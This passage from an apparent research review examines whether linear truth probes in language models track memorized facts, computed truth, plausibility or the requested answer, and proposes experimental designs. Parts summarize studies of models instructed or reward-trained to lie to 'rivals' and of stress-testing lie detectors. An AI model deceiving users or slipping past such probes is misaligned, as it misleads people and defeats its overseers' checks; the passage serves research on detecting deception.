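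Supported hypotheses became up to about ten percentage points less probable, and contradicted ones became more probable. The premise's position on the direction therefore partly determines the hypothesis's position. This effect is stronger evidence than a correlation, and recall of the hypothesis alone would not explain it.

However, this result doesn't prove that the model treated the premise as false, because an intervention that only made the premise less usable by later tokens would also lower supported hypotheses and raise contradicted ones. An equally large shift along the logistic regression direction had a smaller effect than one along the mass-mean direction, so the effect depended on the direction of the shift and not only on its size.

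### Probes trained on facts and tested on passages

*Probing the Geometry of Truth* applies probes trained on simple facts, unchanged, to tasks with the answer in the prompt. It trains four kinds of probe on Llama-3.1-8B, using statements about six topics such as cities and chemical symbols. The tests include 1,000 science questions with a passage, yes-or-no questions about other passages, and 998 news summaries, half of which are false. The paper concludes that the probes generalize to all these tasks. Accuracy usually improved when the prompt listed the possible answers or gave worked examples.

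Unlike the Tokyo premise, these passages didn't deliberately contradict the facts. The correct answer to a science question is true in the world, follows from the passage and is what the prompt asks for, so a probe could be tracking any of the three. The model may also have memorized the answer. The summaries are a better test because a summary's accuracy depends on its article. But the true and false summaries came from different collections, and differences in style could have helped the probes tell them apart.

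The researchers also tested whether wrong examples in the prompt would mislead the probes. They placed either five correct examples or two correct ones followed by three wrong ones before exam questions from MMLU. The results were nearly identical, which is evidence that the probes responded to whether the final answer was correct rather than to the pattern of right and wrong answers before it.

The probes' accuracy was still limited. On TriviaQA, where the model answered from memory, 55.3% of its sampled answers were correct. One probe accepted 80.3% of the answers, and 64.1% of those were correct, which implies that it accepted about 93% of the correct answers but also 65% of the wrong ones. Weak results on a passage may therefore be due to a weak probe as much as to a failure to use the premise.

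The same work found that some models don't have a consistent truth direction. The researchers trained probes on affirmative statements, tested them on negated ones, and counted any AUROC above 0.5 as a success. The table shows how many of the six topics passed.

| Model | Topics |
|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, base and chat | 0 |
| Llama-2-13B and Llama-3.1-8B, base and tuned | 4 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, base | 5 |
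| Llama-3.1-70B, tuned | 6 |

The probes detected structure that Llama-3.1-8B learned in training. Their AUROC for statements about animals was 1.0 on the trained model but only 0.50 to 0.58 on a copy with random weights.

The choice of layer may explain some of the failures on negated statements. The researchers read activations from layer 12 of the base version of Llama-3.1-8B. In the tuned version, Poulis and colleagues found that a direction that reverses under negation and one that doesn't each explained about 33% of the truth-related variation at that layer. The direction that doesn't reverse became dominant only in later layers. A smaller model might have a consistent direction at a layer the researchers didn't test.

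### How context turns the truth vector

Researchers can also fit a direction with and without context and compare the two. *How Context Shapes Truth* did this for individual statements in four models with 3 to 12 billion parameters. For each statement, the researchers told the model to write a supporting or refuting completion, with and without context, and recorded the hidden state just before the model began to write. A completion counted as true if it supported a true statement or refuted a false one.

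The truth vector $v$ is the state before the true completion minus the state before the false one. The angle between the vectors with context ($v_c$) and without it ($v_{nc}$) is

$$\theta = \arccos\left(\frac{v_c\cdot v_{nc}}{\lVert v_c\rVert\,\lVert v_{nc}\rVert}\right).$$

In early layers, the vectors were almost at right angles. The angle between them then shrank to its minimum, still above zero, around layer 15 in the two larger models and between layers 20 and 25 in the two smaller ones. After that, it stayed level or grew again, depending on the dataset.

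One dataset, ConflictQA, provided contexts that agreed with a model's parametric knowledge or contradicted it. Contradictory contexts turned the vector more, and in three of the four models the angle continued to grow in later layers. In the last layer of Llama-3.1-8B, they turned it 13 to 22 degrees more than various kinds of irrelevant text did. Contexts that agreed with the model's knowledge turned it between about 2 degrees more and 10 degrees less than irrelevant text did. The contradictory contexts were longer, averaging 82 words against 51, but most of the irrelevant texts had matching lengths, so length can't explain the whole effect. A more serious problem is that GPT-4 generated the dataset, and these smaller models may not have memorized the answers that the contexts were meant to contradict.

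The way the researchers labelled the completions also limits what the angle can show about truth. For a true statement, $v$ is the "support" state minus the "refute" state, and for a false statement it is the reverse. Relabelling a statement from true to false would therefore reverse both $v_c$ and $v_{nc}$ and leave the angle between them unchanged, so random truth labels would give the same angles. The angles measure how context changes the difference between preparing to support a claim and preparing to refute it, which is closer to the third target than to truth.

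The probes in the same work are more informative. They classified the planned completions as true or false, usually most accurately in the middle layers. They could not have done this from the instruction to support or refute alone, because the label also depended on whether the statement was true.

### Instructions to answer falsely

An instruction to lie makes the answer the prompt asks for differ from the true one, without adding any premise. Long, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?*, asked models to label statements "True" or "False" under a neutral, a truthful or a deceptive instruction. Llama-3.1-8B labelled 97% of simple affirmative statements correctly under the neutral instruction and 10% under the deceptive one. Gemma-2-9B fell from 98% to 16%. Mistral-7B mostly did not follow the instruction to lie and labelled 92% correctly.

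Long and colleagues trained linear probes on the hidden state just before the answer. Under all three instructions, the probes could predict the label the model was about to give, most accurately around layer 14 in Llama and layer 21 in Gemma. They conclude that the factual signal remains and that later layers turn it into the opposite answer.

This may be right, but the probes don't establish it. The researchers trained a separate probe for each instruction to predict the model's answer. When Llama lies about 90% of simple statements, a probe could predict its answers well either by detecting whether a statement is true and reversing the result, or by detecting the planned lie directly.

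Long and colleagues also used sparse autoencoders to compare the features in the hidden states. The deceptive instruction changed these features much more than the neutral one did, most sharply in layers 10 to 16 of Llama. Some features that were active under the truthful instruction became nearly inactive under the deceptive one. These features may represent the instruction rather than the truth of a statement, because the comparison averaged over both true and false statements.

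*The Truth Was Never Gone* separates truth from the requested answer more cleanly. In its main experiment, a system prompt stated a secret value, 0 or 1, and the model was supposed to tell an ally the truth and a rival the opposite. A version of Gemma-2-9B trained with rewards learned to lie to rivals every time. A probe trained to read the secret value in conversations with allies had an AUROC of 0.006 on conversations with rivals. Its AUROC for the requested answer was necessarily 0.994, since that answer is always the opposite of the truth in those conversations. A probe trained on both kinds of conversation recovered the truth perfectly, though it had about twice as many training examples.

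Small differences in the training prompt can determine whether a probe tracks the truth or the requested answer. In one test with Llama-3.1-8B, a probe trained on one wording of the instructions had an AUROC of 0.080 for the truth in conversations with rivals, while a probe trained on another wording had an AUROC of 0.986. Both probes scored perfectly in conversations with allies, where the truth and the requested answer agree.

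### Roles and stories

A conversation can change a truth direction's scores even when the direction was trained to separate truth from lies the model was asked to tell. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) began with a direction that separated right from wrong answers to yes-or-no questions in Gemma 3 27B. After they told the model that it was "opposite day" and showed it two wrong answers, the direction scored wrong answers above right ones.

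The researchers trained a new direction on both ordinary and opposite-day prompts, always labelling answers by their actual truth. This direction still worked under the opposite-day prompt but reversed in other conversations. In one, which the researchers replayed and the model hadn't written, the model's side described the spiritual power of chakras and eventually claimed to be a god. Wrong answers to questions about the topic came to score higher than right ones, while scores for basic science questions stayed roughly the same.

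Recall doesn't easily explain this reversal, because the model's weights didn't change during the conversation. But the reversal may not reflect a change in the model's verdict either. In a scripted argument about whether language models are conscious, the scores moved back and forth as the model took each side. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that the direction follows the role the model is playing. If so, it is closer to the third target, what the prompt asks for, than to truth given a premise.

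Tests with fiction also gave limited evidence that shared words alone don't make a claim score as true, though the researchers tested only two stories. After a story about a civilization inside the sun, the scores for questions about the story barely changed. A story about a language model becoming conscious had a somewhat larger effect, but still much less than the conversations did. Both stories covered the same subjects as the test questions, so if shared words were enough, the effects should have been larger. The model may have treated the stories as fiction and the questions as being about the real world.

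### Copying a stated fact

A truth direction that responds to premises appears to depend on more than memorized facts. In the secret-value game, for example, the model couldn't have memorized whether the value was 0 or 1 in a particular prompt, yet a probe could recover it. But the model may just have copied the number forward from the system prompt, and a probe can detect a copied number whether or not the model represents truth.

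The Eiffel Tower example has the same weakness, but it is less obvious because the premise mentions "Tokyo" rather than "Japan". The model strongly associates the two words, which could raise the score of "The Eiffel Tower is in Japan" even if the prompt said that engineers had refused to move the tower to Tokyo. A convincing test needs pairs of premises that use the same words but support opposite conclusions.

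A variant of the secret-value game made copying harder by giving a rule instead of the value, such as that the value is 1 if one queue holds fewer items than another. In Gemma-2-9B, a probe could read a stated value by layer 4, but a probe for the inferred value stayed at chance through layer 16 and became perfect only in later layers. This delay suggests that the model worked out the value instead of copying it from a single token.

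That probe was trained on the inferred values, so its success doesn't show that stated and inferred truths share a direction. When the researcher applied directions trained on stated values to inferred ones without retraining, AUROC fell as low as 0.282 in the reward-trained Gemma model. Retrained probes reached 1.0 on the same task by layer 24. The comparison is imperfect because this model lied to rivals in all of the stated-value trials but only 24% of the inferred-value ones. Even so, a linear probe could recover the information from the model, while a direction that worked perfectly on stated values failed to detect it.

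## Statements whose truth must be computed

The rules in the secret-value game required a model to work out something that the prompt didn't state. Arithmetic, counting and logical combination also require this, but the prompt doesn't have to supply a premise. For example, a model may never have seen "(37 + 15)/(12 − 8) = 13", but it can calculate whether the equation is true. If the general explanation is right, true and false equations like this will separate along a direction fitted to memorized facts, provided the model works out which are true, whereas the recall explanation predicts that they won't.

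Short sums are a weak version of this test. There are only 9,801 additions of two numbers from 1 to 99, and a large model may have seen most of them. *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning* (2022) found that GPT-J-6B's accuracy on multiplication depended strongly on how often the numbers occurred in its training data. Four numbers from the same range give about 96 million combinations, before choosing the operations, so a model is much less likely to have memorized the exact statement.

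A model can solve new sums without having learned arithmetic in general. *Too Big to Think* (2025) describes a small transformer that solved unseen single-digit problems such as 5 + 7 perfectly, but got 0% of additions right when the numbers ranged from 0 to 19. Even a narrow method is enough for testing whether truth directions generalize beyond memorized facts, as long as the model gets its answer without recalling the statement.

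### Negation

Negation is the simplest case, because the model only has to combine one stored fact with the word "not", but early probes failed at it. Levinstein and Herrmann rebuilt Azaria and Mitchell's neural network probes for a 33-billion-parameter Llama model. Probes trained on affirmative statements about other topics were 81% to 83% accurate on scientific facts, but only 37% to 41% accurate on negated facts such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". A probe that ignored "not" would have scored below 20%, so these probes' answers were only partly reversed.

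Levinstein and Herrmann then added the affirmative versions of the test statements to the training data, along with 550 negated statements about companies. Accuracy on the negated facts rose only to 53–60%. They concluded that the probes had probably learned something that merely correlates with truth in affirmative sentences. But negated statements made up only about 3% of the training data, so the probes could fit the data well without learning how negation works.

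Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, explained the failure with two directions. Along the general direction, $t_G$, true statements lie on one side and false ones on the other, whether or not they contain "not". Along the polarity-sensitive direction, $t_P$, the order reverses when the statement is negated. To find both, a researcher needs each fact in four forms. Let $t_A$ be the average hidden state of true affirmative statements minus that of false ones, and $t_N$ the same difference for negated statements. Then

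$$t_G \propto t_A + t_N, \qquad t_P \propto t_A - t_N.$$

In the made-up example below, the first coordinate lies along $t_G$ and the second along $t_P$. The affirmative probe is (2, 4), the mass-mean direction from the first two rows.

| Statement | Truth | Hidden state | Affirmative probe | General direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | True | (1, 2) | 10 | 1 |
| Paris is in Kenya | False | (−1, −2) | −10 | −1 |
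| Paris is not in Kenya | True | (1, −2) | −6 | 1 |
| Paris is not in France | False | (−1, 2) | 6 | −1 |

The affirmative probe ranks the first two statements correctly and the last two in reverse. If the second coordinate shrank from 2 to 0.5, the same method would give the direction (2, 1), which classifies all four correctly. Whether a probe trained on affirmative sentences also works on negated ones therefore depends on which signal is larger.

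The second coordinate shows whether the sentence names the right country, regardless of "not". This is the match between stated and retrieved attributes that the comparison account describes. The first coordinate requires another step because the model has to reverse the match when the sentence is negated. "Paris is not in Kenya" is true because the named country doesn't match the memorized one, so a direction that gives this sentence a high score must reflect more than successful recall.

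Bürger and colleagues found the same two-dimensional pattern in several models. In their tests, a linear classifier also detected lies with 93.8% accuracy across 52 scenarios that were more realistic.

Vicidomini repeated the four-way comparison on Qwen2.5-1.5B. At layer 14, a direction fitted to affirmative statements had an AUROC of 0.981 on new affirmative facts but 0.079 on negated ones. The general direction reached 0.954 on the negated facts, although fitting it required negated examples. Vicidomini also fitted the dominant direction to a mixture of affirmative and negated pairs. At layer 15, this direction was nearly parallel to $t_P$ (cosine 0.959) but not to $t_G$ (0.157), so the match was a much larger signal than truth in this small model.

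### How the layers change the result

Poulis and colleagues showed in April 2026 that the balance between the two signals depends on the layer. In Llama-3.1-8B, $t_P$ explained about 38% of the truth-related variation at layer 7 and $t_G$ about 9%. The two were equally strong at layer 12, which Bürger and colleagues had analysed. By layer 16, $t_G$ was stronger and $t_P$ was fading. This shift explains why the reversal on negated city statements appears in layers 4 to 10 and disappears in the middle layers.

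Poulis and colleagues conclude that the two-dimensional pattern is a stage in the model's processing, not a fixed property of how it represents truth, and that early probes capture surface features such as sentence polarity. But the early signal contains more than surface features, because a probe can rank negated statements perfectly backwards only if it distinguishes right countries from wrong ones, and no surface feature of the sentence reveals which are right. By then, the model seems to have compared the country with its memory but not yet applied the "not".

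Separate evidence also places this step in the middle layers. *How Language Models Process Negation* (Zhou, Zhou et al., 2026) studied prompts such as "An animal that is not an amphibian is a". In Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, attention first carried information from "not" to the word it negates. Attention in the middle layers then passed on a combined representation of "not an amphibian", which favoured words such as "mammal". The models were completing sentences rather than judging them, so the same mechanism may not produce $t_G$, even though both appear in the middle layers.

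### From one fact to three operations

To find out how far truth directions extend beyond recall, Poulis and colleagues built nine tasks of increasing difficulty.

| Task | What it requires | Example |
|---|---|---|
| F0 | One fact | The city of Boston is in the United States |
| F1 | One fact and a negation | The city of Boston is not in Australia |
| F2 | Two facts joined by "and" | It is the case both that Paris is in France and that Dortmund is in Germany |
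| F3 | Counting over two cities | Exactly 2 of these cities are in France: Paris, Marseille |
| F4 | Counting over five cities | Exactly 2 of these cities are in Germany: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Dortmund |
| F5 | Two counts over six cities | Exactly 2 of these cities are in Germany and exactly 1 is in Greece: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Berlin, Boston |
| A1 | One operation | 37 + 15 = 52 |
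| A2 | Two operations | (37 + 15) − 4 = 48 |
| A3 | Three operations | (37 + 15)/(12 − 8) = 13 |

The factual tasks all use the locations of cities, so missing facts are unlikely to explain a drop from F0 to F5. In the arithmetic tasks, the numbers range from 1 to 99, and each wrong answer is off by 1 to 10. Half of the statements in every task are true. Poulis and colleagues trained a linear probe on the last token at every layer of four models: the 3- and 8-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3 and the 2- and 9-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 2. The detailed results below are for Llama-3.1-8B.

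Probes trained and tested on the same task were almost perfect on F0 to F3 by the early or middle layers. For arithmetic, and for counting over longer lists, probes could detect truth only in much later layers. We would expect this delay if the direction represents the model's conclusion about whether a statement is true, since the model has to compute an equation's result before it can reach one. But we would expect it equally if computed truth has its own direction.

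Counting also limited the probes' accuracy. Probes trained and tested on F3 had an AUROC of about 1, but on F4 it was 0.75 to 0.8. Most of the drop came when the list grew from two cities to three, and adding a fourth and fifth made little difference. Poulis and colleagues suggest that the model can check two cities separately, but with three it has to count.

A similar shortcut may explain why probes trained on single facts did well on "and". If each correct fact adds 1 to a score and each incorrect fact subtracts 1, statements with two correct facts score 2 and the others score 0 or −2, so true conjunctions rank above false ones without any logical operation. This sum can't handle "exactly 2 of these cities", because a third correct fact raises the score but makes the statement false. It can't handle negation either, so the transfer from F0 to F1 is better evidence of computed truth than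 the transfer from F0 to F2.

### Transfer between facts and sums

Probes trained on one task and applied unchanged to another give a more direct test. At layer 25, probes trained on F0 worked well on F1 and F2 but much less well on the counting tasks. Training on a harder task didn't solve the problem. Probes trained on F3 had an AUROC of only about 0.6 on F4, and in arithmetic, probes trained on A2 reached about 0.65 on A3. When the model wasn't instructed to judge the statement, probes also transferred little between arithmetic and simple facts.

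The poor transfer between F0 and A1 is the best evidence here for separate directions. Probes trained on single-operation equations could distinguish true ones from false ones, so the information was linearly represented, but a direction that worked on statements about cities largely failed to detect it.

Even this result doesn't rule out a shared direction. For F0, the truth direction accounted for 17% of the variation in the hidden states at layer 25. For A1, it accounted for 1%, while a single other direction accounted for 33%. Suppose true and false equations lie at +1 and −1 along a shared truth direction, giving a variance of 1, and some irrelevant property, such as the size of the numbers, produces bell-shaped variation with a variance of 32 along a second direction. City statements don't vary along that second direction, so a probe trained on them can give it any weight without becoming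 less accurate on them. If the probe weights both directions equally, its AUROC on the equations is only about 0.60, even though it includes the full shared direction.

A probe trained on both cities and equations would have to avoid such irrelevant variation. Liu and colleagues found that variety in the training data improved transfer to new tasks, so the experiment is worth trying. The probe would also have to work on a third kind of statement, such as one about counting, because it could succeed on the two training tasks by adding together two unrelated signals.

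### Asking the model to judge

In the tests so far, the model read each statement without any instruction. Poulis and colleagues also tested putting "Is the following correct?" before the statement and "Answer:" after it. With this prompt, arithmetic probes from Llama-3.1-8B transferred almost perfectly to F0, F1 and F2, but still failed on the harder factual tasks, F3 to F5.

The instruction changed the directions. Probes trained with it had low cosine similarity to probes trained without it, but probes trained with differently worded instructions were closely aligned with each other. The instruction also delayed the arithmetic signal. AUROC on A1 and A2 jumped at a particular layer without the instruction, but with it, AUROC rose gradually and peaked only in the final layers. Probes did worse on A3, F4 and F5 with the instruction than without it.

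Extra text alone didn't improve transfer. When Poulis and colleagues replaced the question with "Read the following sentence" or the meaningless "Green table running bright", the directions shifted somewhat, but probes trained on arithmetic did no better on facts. When they kept the question but omitted the closing cue "Answer:", the directions stayed close to those found without any instruction.

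Asking for a judgement may lead the model to represent retrieved and computed truth in the same way. This would support the general explanation, at least when the model is actively judging. But the model also prepares its next word at the last token before an answer. "Yes" is the right reply to both "37 + 15 = 52" and "The city of Paris is in France", so the probe may be detecting the planned reply instead of truth. Asking "Is the following *incorrect*?" would distinguish these possibilities, because "yes" would then be the right reply to false statements.

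The benefit also varied between model families. In the Gemma models, it appeared mainly when probes trained on the harder factual tasks were applied to the simpler ones. The failure to transfer to the harder factual tasks occurred in all four models, with or without the instruction.

### Calculating a result and checking it

A model can compute the right answer without using it to judge a statement. *The Validation Gap* tested four models with 1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters on short word problems. Some solutions contained the same error twice, as in "5 + 8 = 16. Thus, Jane has 16 apples." All four models could complete the sum correctly when asked for it. Yet Qwen-2.5-1.5B correctly classified only 12% of the prompt pairs that contained such an error, usually calling the wrong solution valid.

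The order of processing seems to explain this. The models checked whether the two written numbers agreed in their middle layers, but a linear probe could read the correct sum only in higher layers. Adding the Qwen model's hidden state from layer 22 to layer 1 raised accuracy on these errors by about 81 percentage points. The model calculated the missing information, but too late for the check. A truth probe on such equations could fail for the same reason, even if retrieved and computed truth would share a direction once the model had made the comparison.

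Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025), in *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, found both a right answer and a wrong one in the same hidden state. They gave a Gemma model with 2 billion parameters three-digit additions and chose a sample in which it got the first digit of the answer wrong about half the time. At the equals sign, before the model had answered, probes on the late layers predicted the correct first digit with more than 90% accuracy, and they were about as accurate at predicting the digit the model would write.

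A probe might achieve this by doing the addition itself. Sun and colleagues checked by training probes at layer 5, where probes could already read the digits of the two numbers with 88% to 100% accuracy. Probes could read the correct sum only in much later layers, so they probably relied on work the model had done in between. One successful error detector compared the outputs of two probes, one for the correct digit and one for the model's digit. The researchers built in that comparison, so the detector's success doesn't show that the model represents its own answer as false.

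*LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say* (Yuchi, Du and Eisner, 2026) tested seven models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on questions such as whether 5.7 × 10² or 580 is larger. The models answered only 50% to 70% correctly, even though the information was present in their hidden states, where linear probes were 94% to 99% accurate. Some of this gap may come from the prompts, because the models saw a worked example before answering and the probes used prompts without one. Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B almost always chose the second number, apparently imitating the example.

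### One direction or several

These results allow two interpretations of Poulis and colleagues' experiment. Retrieved and computed truth may have separate directions, at least until an instruction aligns them. Or both may share one direction, with statements separating along it only after the model has classified them as true or false, which it often fails to do for harder statements. Ying and colleagues found strong transfer between factual and logical claims, but many of their logical claims were textbook rules that required little computation.

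The models' own accuracy could help to decide, but Poulis and colleagues left it for future work. Suppose a model judges 65% of true statements and 65% of false ones correctly, and a direction registers each yes-or-no verdict perfectly. Counting ties as half, its AUROC is

$$0.65^2 + \frac{1}{2}\,(2 \times 0.65 \times 0.35) = 0.65.$$

This equals the A2 probes' score on A3. An AUROC of 0.65 could therefore mean either that the direction transferred perfectly but the model was often wrong, or that the direction transferred badly but the model was usually right.

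Researchers could separate these cases by asking the model about every equation, then testing the factual probe on the equations it judged correctly and on those it judged incorrectly. If a single direction represents the model's verdict for both facts and equations, the probe should label the first group correctly and reverse the labels on the second. If the probe fails on the first group but a retrained probe succeeds, separate directions are more likely, though the problem of irrelevant variation still applies. If the retrained probe also fails, the model may not have formed a linear verdict at that layer, or may form one only when asked.

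A model's answers don't always reflect its internal representation of truth, as the number comparisons show, and the same problem arises with negation. Zhou and colleagues tested six models that completed 92% to 97% of ordinary prompts correctly but only 45% to 58% of negated ones. Blocking attention in the later layers raised the best accuracy on negated prompts to between 64% and 69%, so those layers had been turning some correct answers into wrong ones. A probe on the middle layers could therefore classify a statement correctly even when the model's final answer is wrong.

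Sorting by accuracy also changes which statements remain. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) points out that a probe can predict which answers are correct across questions by detecting which questions are hard. Comparing "37 + 15 = 52" with "37 + 15 = 54" avoids this because the sum is equally hard in both. But the sums a model gets right are more likely to contain numbers that were common in its training data, so selecting them could bring memorization back into the test.

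Sums in unusual number bases can avoid this problem. *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023) tested two-digit addition in bases 8, 9, 11 and 16. In base 9, 37 + 15 is 53, not the familiar 52. If a model judged such sums correctly and a probe trained on ordinary facts ranked 53 above 52, memory of the decimal sum couldn't explain the result.

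## Experimental designs that separate the explanations

Testing sums in base 9 would rule out memorization of the result as an explanation, but not plausibility. A model that can compute 37 + 15 in base 9 also assigns a high probability to 53 after the equals sign, so a probe that tracked only a sentence's probability would also rank the true equation first. To separate all the explanations, researchers need several kinds of statement for which the explanations predict different results.

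The table shows what each explanation predicts for a frozen probe, which researchers train on familiar facts and then apply unchanged. "High" means an AUROC well above 0.5. Except in the second row, the predictions assume that the model has the information it needs.

| Statements | Recall explanation | General explanation | Comparison account | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known facts | High | High | High | High |
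| Events after the cutoff, no information | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | Above 0.5 if the likelier outcome usually happened |
| The same events, with a passage | 0.5 | High | 0.5 | High |
| Invented entities described in a passage | 0.5 | High | 0.5 | High |
| New calculations | 0.5 | High | 0.5 | High if the model expects the right result |
| Right answers against strongly associated wrong ones, when the model knows the right answer | About 0.5 | High | High if the model retrieves the right answer | 0.5 or lower |

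The comparison account in this table assumes that the model compares stated attributes only with memorized ones. If the model can also compare them with attributes from a passage or a calculation, the account predicts high scores for statements where these match too. It then differs from the general explanation only where a match doesn't make a statement true, as in "Paris is not in France".

Statements about events after the model's training cutoff are useful mainly as a baseline. A researcher can measure the truth direction's AUROC on these statements, then add a passage about the events to the prompt and measure it again. The statements and their base rates stay the same, so a rise in AUROC must come from the passage. The rise still wouldn't show whether the direction tracks truth or plausibility, because the passage also makes the right answer more plausible.

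Separating those two explanations requires statements for which the alternative predicts the wrong ranking. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin et al., 2026) built three datasets of this kind. In the first, the true answer is less probable than the false one. In the second, the true answer contradicts the belief of a character the model is playing. In the third, the true answer breaks an instruction. For example, the prompt asks for 7 + 6 in square brackets, and the choices are "(13)" and "[11]". Each of the eight existing probes tested failed on at least one dataset. A new probe passed all three after training on elementary facts and on answers that conflicted with instructions.

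### One statement under two passages

The strongest prompt design uses two passages that contain exactly the same words but support opposite conclusions. The complete item below uses two invented birds.

Passage A: "The dovrin and the tessil are birds of the Keld islands. The dovrin hunts after dark and sleeps through the day. The tessil hunts through the day and sleeps after dark."

Passage B: "The dovrin and the tessil are birds of the Keld islands. The tessil hunts after dark and sleeps through the day. The dovrin hunts through the day and sleeps after dark."

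The researcher adds one of four statements to the end of each passage and records the hidden state at the statement's full stop.

| Statement | After passage A | After passage B |
|---|---|---|
| The dovrin is nocturnal | True | False |
| The dovrin is diurnal | False | True |
| The dovrin is not nocturnal | False | True |
| The dovrin is not diurnal | True | False |

Neither passage contains "nocturnal" or "diurnal", so the model has to infer the answer from the bird's habits. The statement repeats only the bird's name, which it needs to identify its subject. Both passages mention hunting after dark, so the association between that phrase and "nocturnal" can't distinguish them, and the model has to keep track of which bird the phrase describes.

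Each statement is true once and false once, so its wording and its plausibility without a passage can't predict the label. Schouten and colleagues' SNLI tests lacked this protection, and the hypotheses alone gave clues to the answers. Each passage also comes before equal numbers of true and false statements, so the passage alone can't predict the label either. Von Klinski and colleagues needed a similar precaution when they studied 8,916 responses from models answering normally or playing characters such as a flat-earther. At first, the false answers always followed a character's prompt and the true ones never did, so a probe could succeed by recognizing the prompt. When they put both true and false answers after the character's prompt, many probes failed.

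A probe that scored the passage and the statement separately and added the two scores would also fail on the dovrin item. Suppose it gives passage A 3 points, passage B 1 point, "nocturnal" 2 points and "diurnal" 0 points. The true affirmative combinations score 5 and 1, and the false ones both score 3. One true combination outranks both false ones and the other outranks neither, so the AUROC is 0.5. Any other additive scores give the same AUROC.

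Using two passages doesn't control for how probable a statement is given the passage before it. Passage A makes "nocturnal" the likely word after "The dovrin is", so the true statement is also the more probable one. Negated statements can separate truth from probability if "nocturnal" is still the likely word after "The dovrin is not", because the likely ending then makes the statement false. The researcher can measure the probability of each final word and calculate AUROC separately for comparisons in which the false statement has the more probable ending. A probe that tracks probability would score below 0.5 on these comparisons.

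If too few negated statements qualify, the researcher can use a method from von Klinski and colleagues, who made false answers more probable by showing the model incorrectly answered examples and a scoring rule that rewarded wrong answers. A probe that still scored true statements above false ones would be tracking more than how probable the model finds a statement. If the probe failed, the result would be harder to interpret, because Lampinen and colleagues found that an "opposite day" prompt with wrong examples could reverse a truth direction's scores.

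The negated statements also separate the general explanation from a comparison account that includes the passage. After passage A, "The dovrin is not nocturnal" is false even though it names the attribute given in the passage. The frozen probe should be trained on familiar facts in both affirmative and negated form, because otherwise it may fail on "not" for the reason Bürger and colleagues identified.

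In the item above, the bird that hunts after dark is always described first, so half the items should reverse the order of the last two sentences to keep position from serving as a cue. The experiment also needs other kinds of inference, such as who owns a boat after a sale or which of two towns lies downstream, because success on nocturnal birds alone might depend on something particular to that topic.

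Suppose the frozen probe has an AUROC of 0.98 on familiar facts and 0.90 on these items, with similar scores for affirmative and negated statements. Recall couldn't explain the score on these items, because the model has no stored facts about dovrins. If the score also stayed high where the false statement had the more probable ending, plausibility couldn't explain it either.

### A synthetic world with controlled exposure

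The two-passage design supplies new information in the prompt. A training design can test conclusions that a model infers from its own weights and that were never stated in its training data. The researcher trains a small model from scratch on text about an invented world and controls how often each fact appears.

Experiments could start from the setup in *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners* (Wang, Yue and colleagues, 2024), which trained eight-layer models on basic facts and on some of the conclusions that follow from them by a rule. One rule combined two steps: if Barack's wife is Michelle and Michelle was born in 1964, then Barack's wife was born in 1964. The model fitted its training data after about 14,000 training steps, but until then its accuracy on unseen conclusions never exceeded 9.2%. It reached nearly 100% only after about 50 times as much training. On conclusions whose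 basic facts had never been part of a two-step conclusion in training, accuracy stayed at zero even after 2 million training steps.

Wang and colleagues found that a model could apply a rule for comparing two values, such as ages, to facts it had never used with that rule in training, but could not do the same with a two-step rule, which chains two facts. They traced the difference to where the model stores facts. For the two-step rule, the model needs a copy of the second fact in its later layers, and training doesn't lead it to store one there unless the fact serves as a second step. For a comparison, it looks up both values in its earlier layers, so one copy of each is enough.

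A test of truth directions should therefore use comparisons, since the model must be able to reach the unseen conclusions. Long training doesn't guarantee that it can. *Is Grokking Worthwhile?* (2026) found that a model can generalize after long training without using a general circuit for the rule, so researchers should check the model's performance on the exact type of conclusion in the test.

Suppose the world has 1,000 people and the training text gives most of their ages. The text also includes statements about pairs of people. Random draws decide whether some of these are true, such as "Ada taught Bram", so the model can only memorize them. Others, such as "Ada is older than Bram", follow from the ages. The researcher randomly assigns each pair to appear 0, 1, 10 or 100 times. For pairs assigned 0, the text must also exclude the reversed wording ("Bram is younger than Ada") and any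 false version. Some people's ages never appear, either directly or through comparisons.

Some training examples must be false, because Ravfogel and colleagues found that the fully trainable version of their toy model formed no truth direction without false examples. They name rules and multiple relations as natural extensions of the model, and this design would add both.

The researcher trains the probe on some of the teaching statements that appeared 100 times, then freezes it. Age comparisons would be poor training data even if they appeared 100 times, because Wang and colleagues found signs that models move from memorizing such conclusions to working them out. The table gives hypothetical results for statements the probe has not seen.

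| Statement | Times in training | Model's accuracy | AUROC, recall explanation | AUROC, general explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who taught whom | 100 | 99% | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Who taught whom | 10 | 90% | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Who taught whom | 1 | 60% | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Who taught whom | 0 | 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Who is older, both ages known | 0 | 95% | 0.50 | 0.95 |
| Who is older, neither age known | 0 | 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 |

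These figures assume that the direction registers a yes-or-no verdict and that the model is equally accurate on true and false statements, in which case AUROC equals accuracy. The explanations make different predictions only for the unseen comparisons that the model can derive. The comparisons where the model knows neither age test whether it can use other clues to the answer. Both ages must be unknown because a model that knows Bram is 95 can guess that Ada is younger.

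The design also needs a second memorized relation, such as who lives next door to whom. If a probe trained on statements about teaching also fails on statements about neighbours, the direction doesn't transfer between relations, and its failure on statements about ages would not be evidence about calculated truth.

Repeating a fact in training may not be enough for a model to recall it in a new sentence. In *Facts in Stats*, Behnia, Deora and Thrampoulidis (2025) trained four-layer models on 100 facts and ten sentence patterns, varying how many patterns each fact appeared in. The models always learned to recall the facts in the patterns used for training. But for some types of data, when each fact appeared in very few patterns, the models couldn't recall it in others, however long they were trained. Facts that appear 10 or 100 times should therefore appear in several wordings, and a separate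 comparison should vary the wordings while keeping the count fixed.

### Varying memorization in larger models

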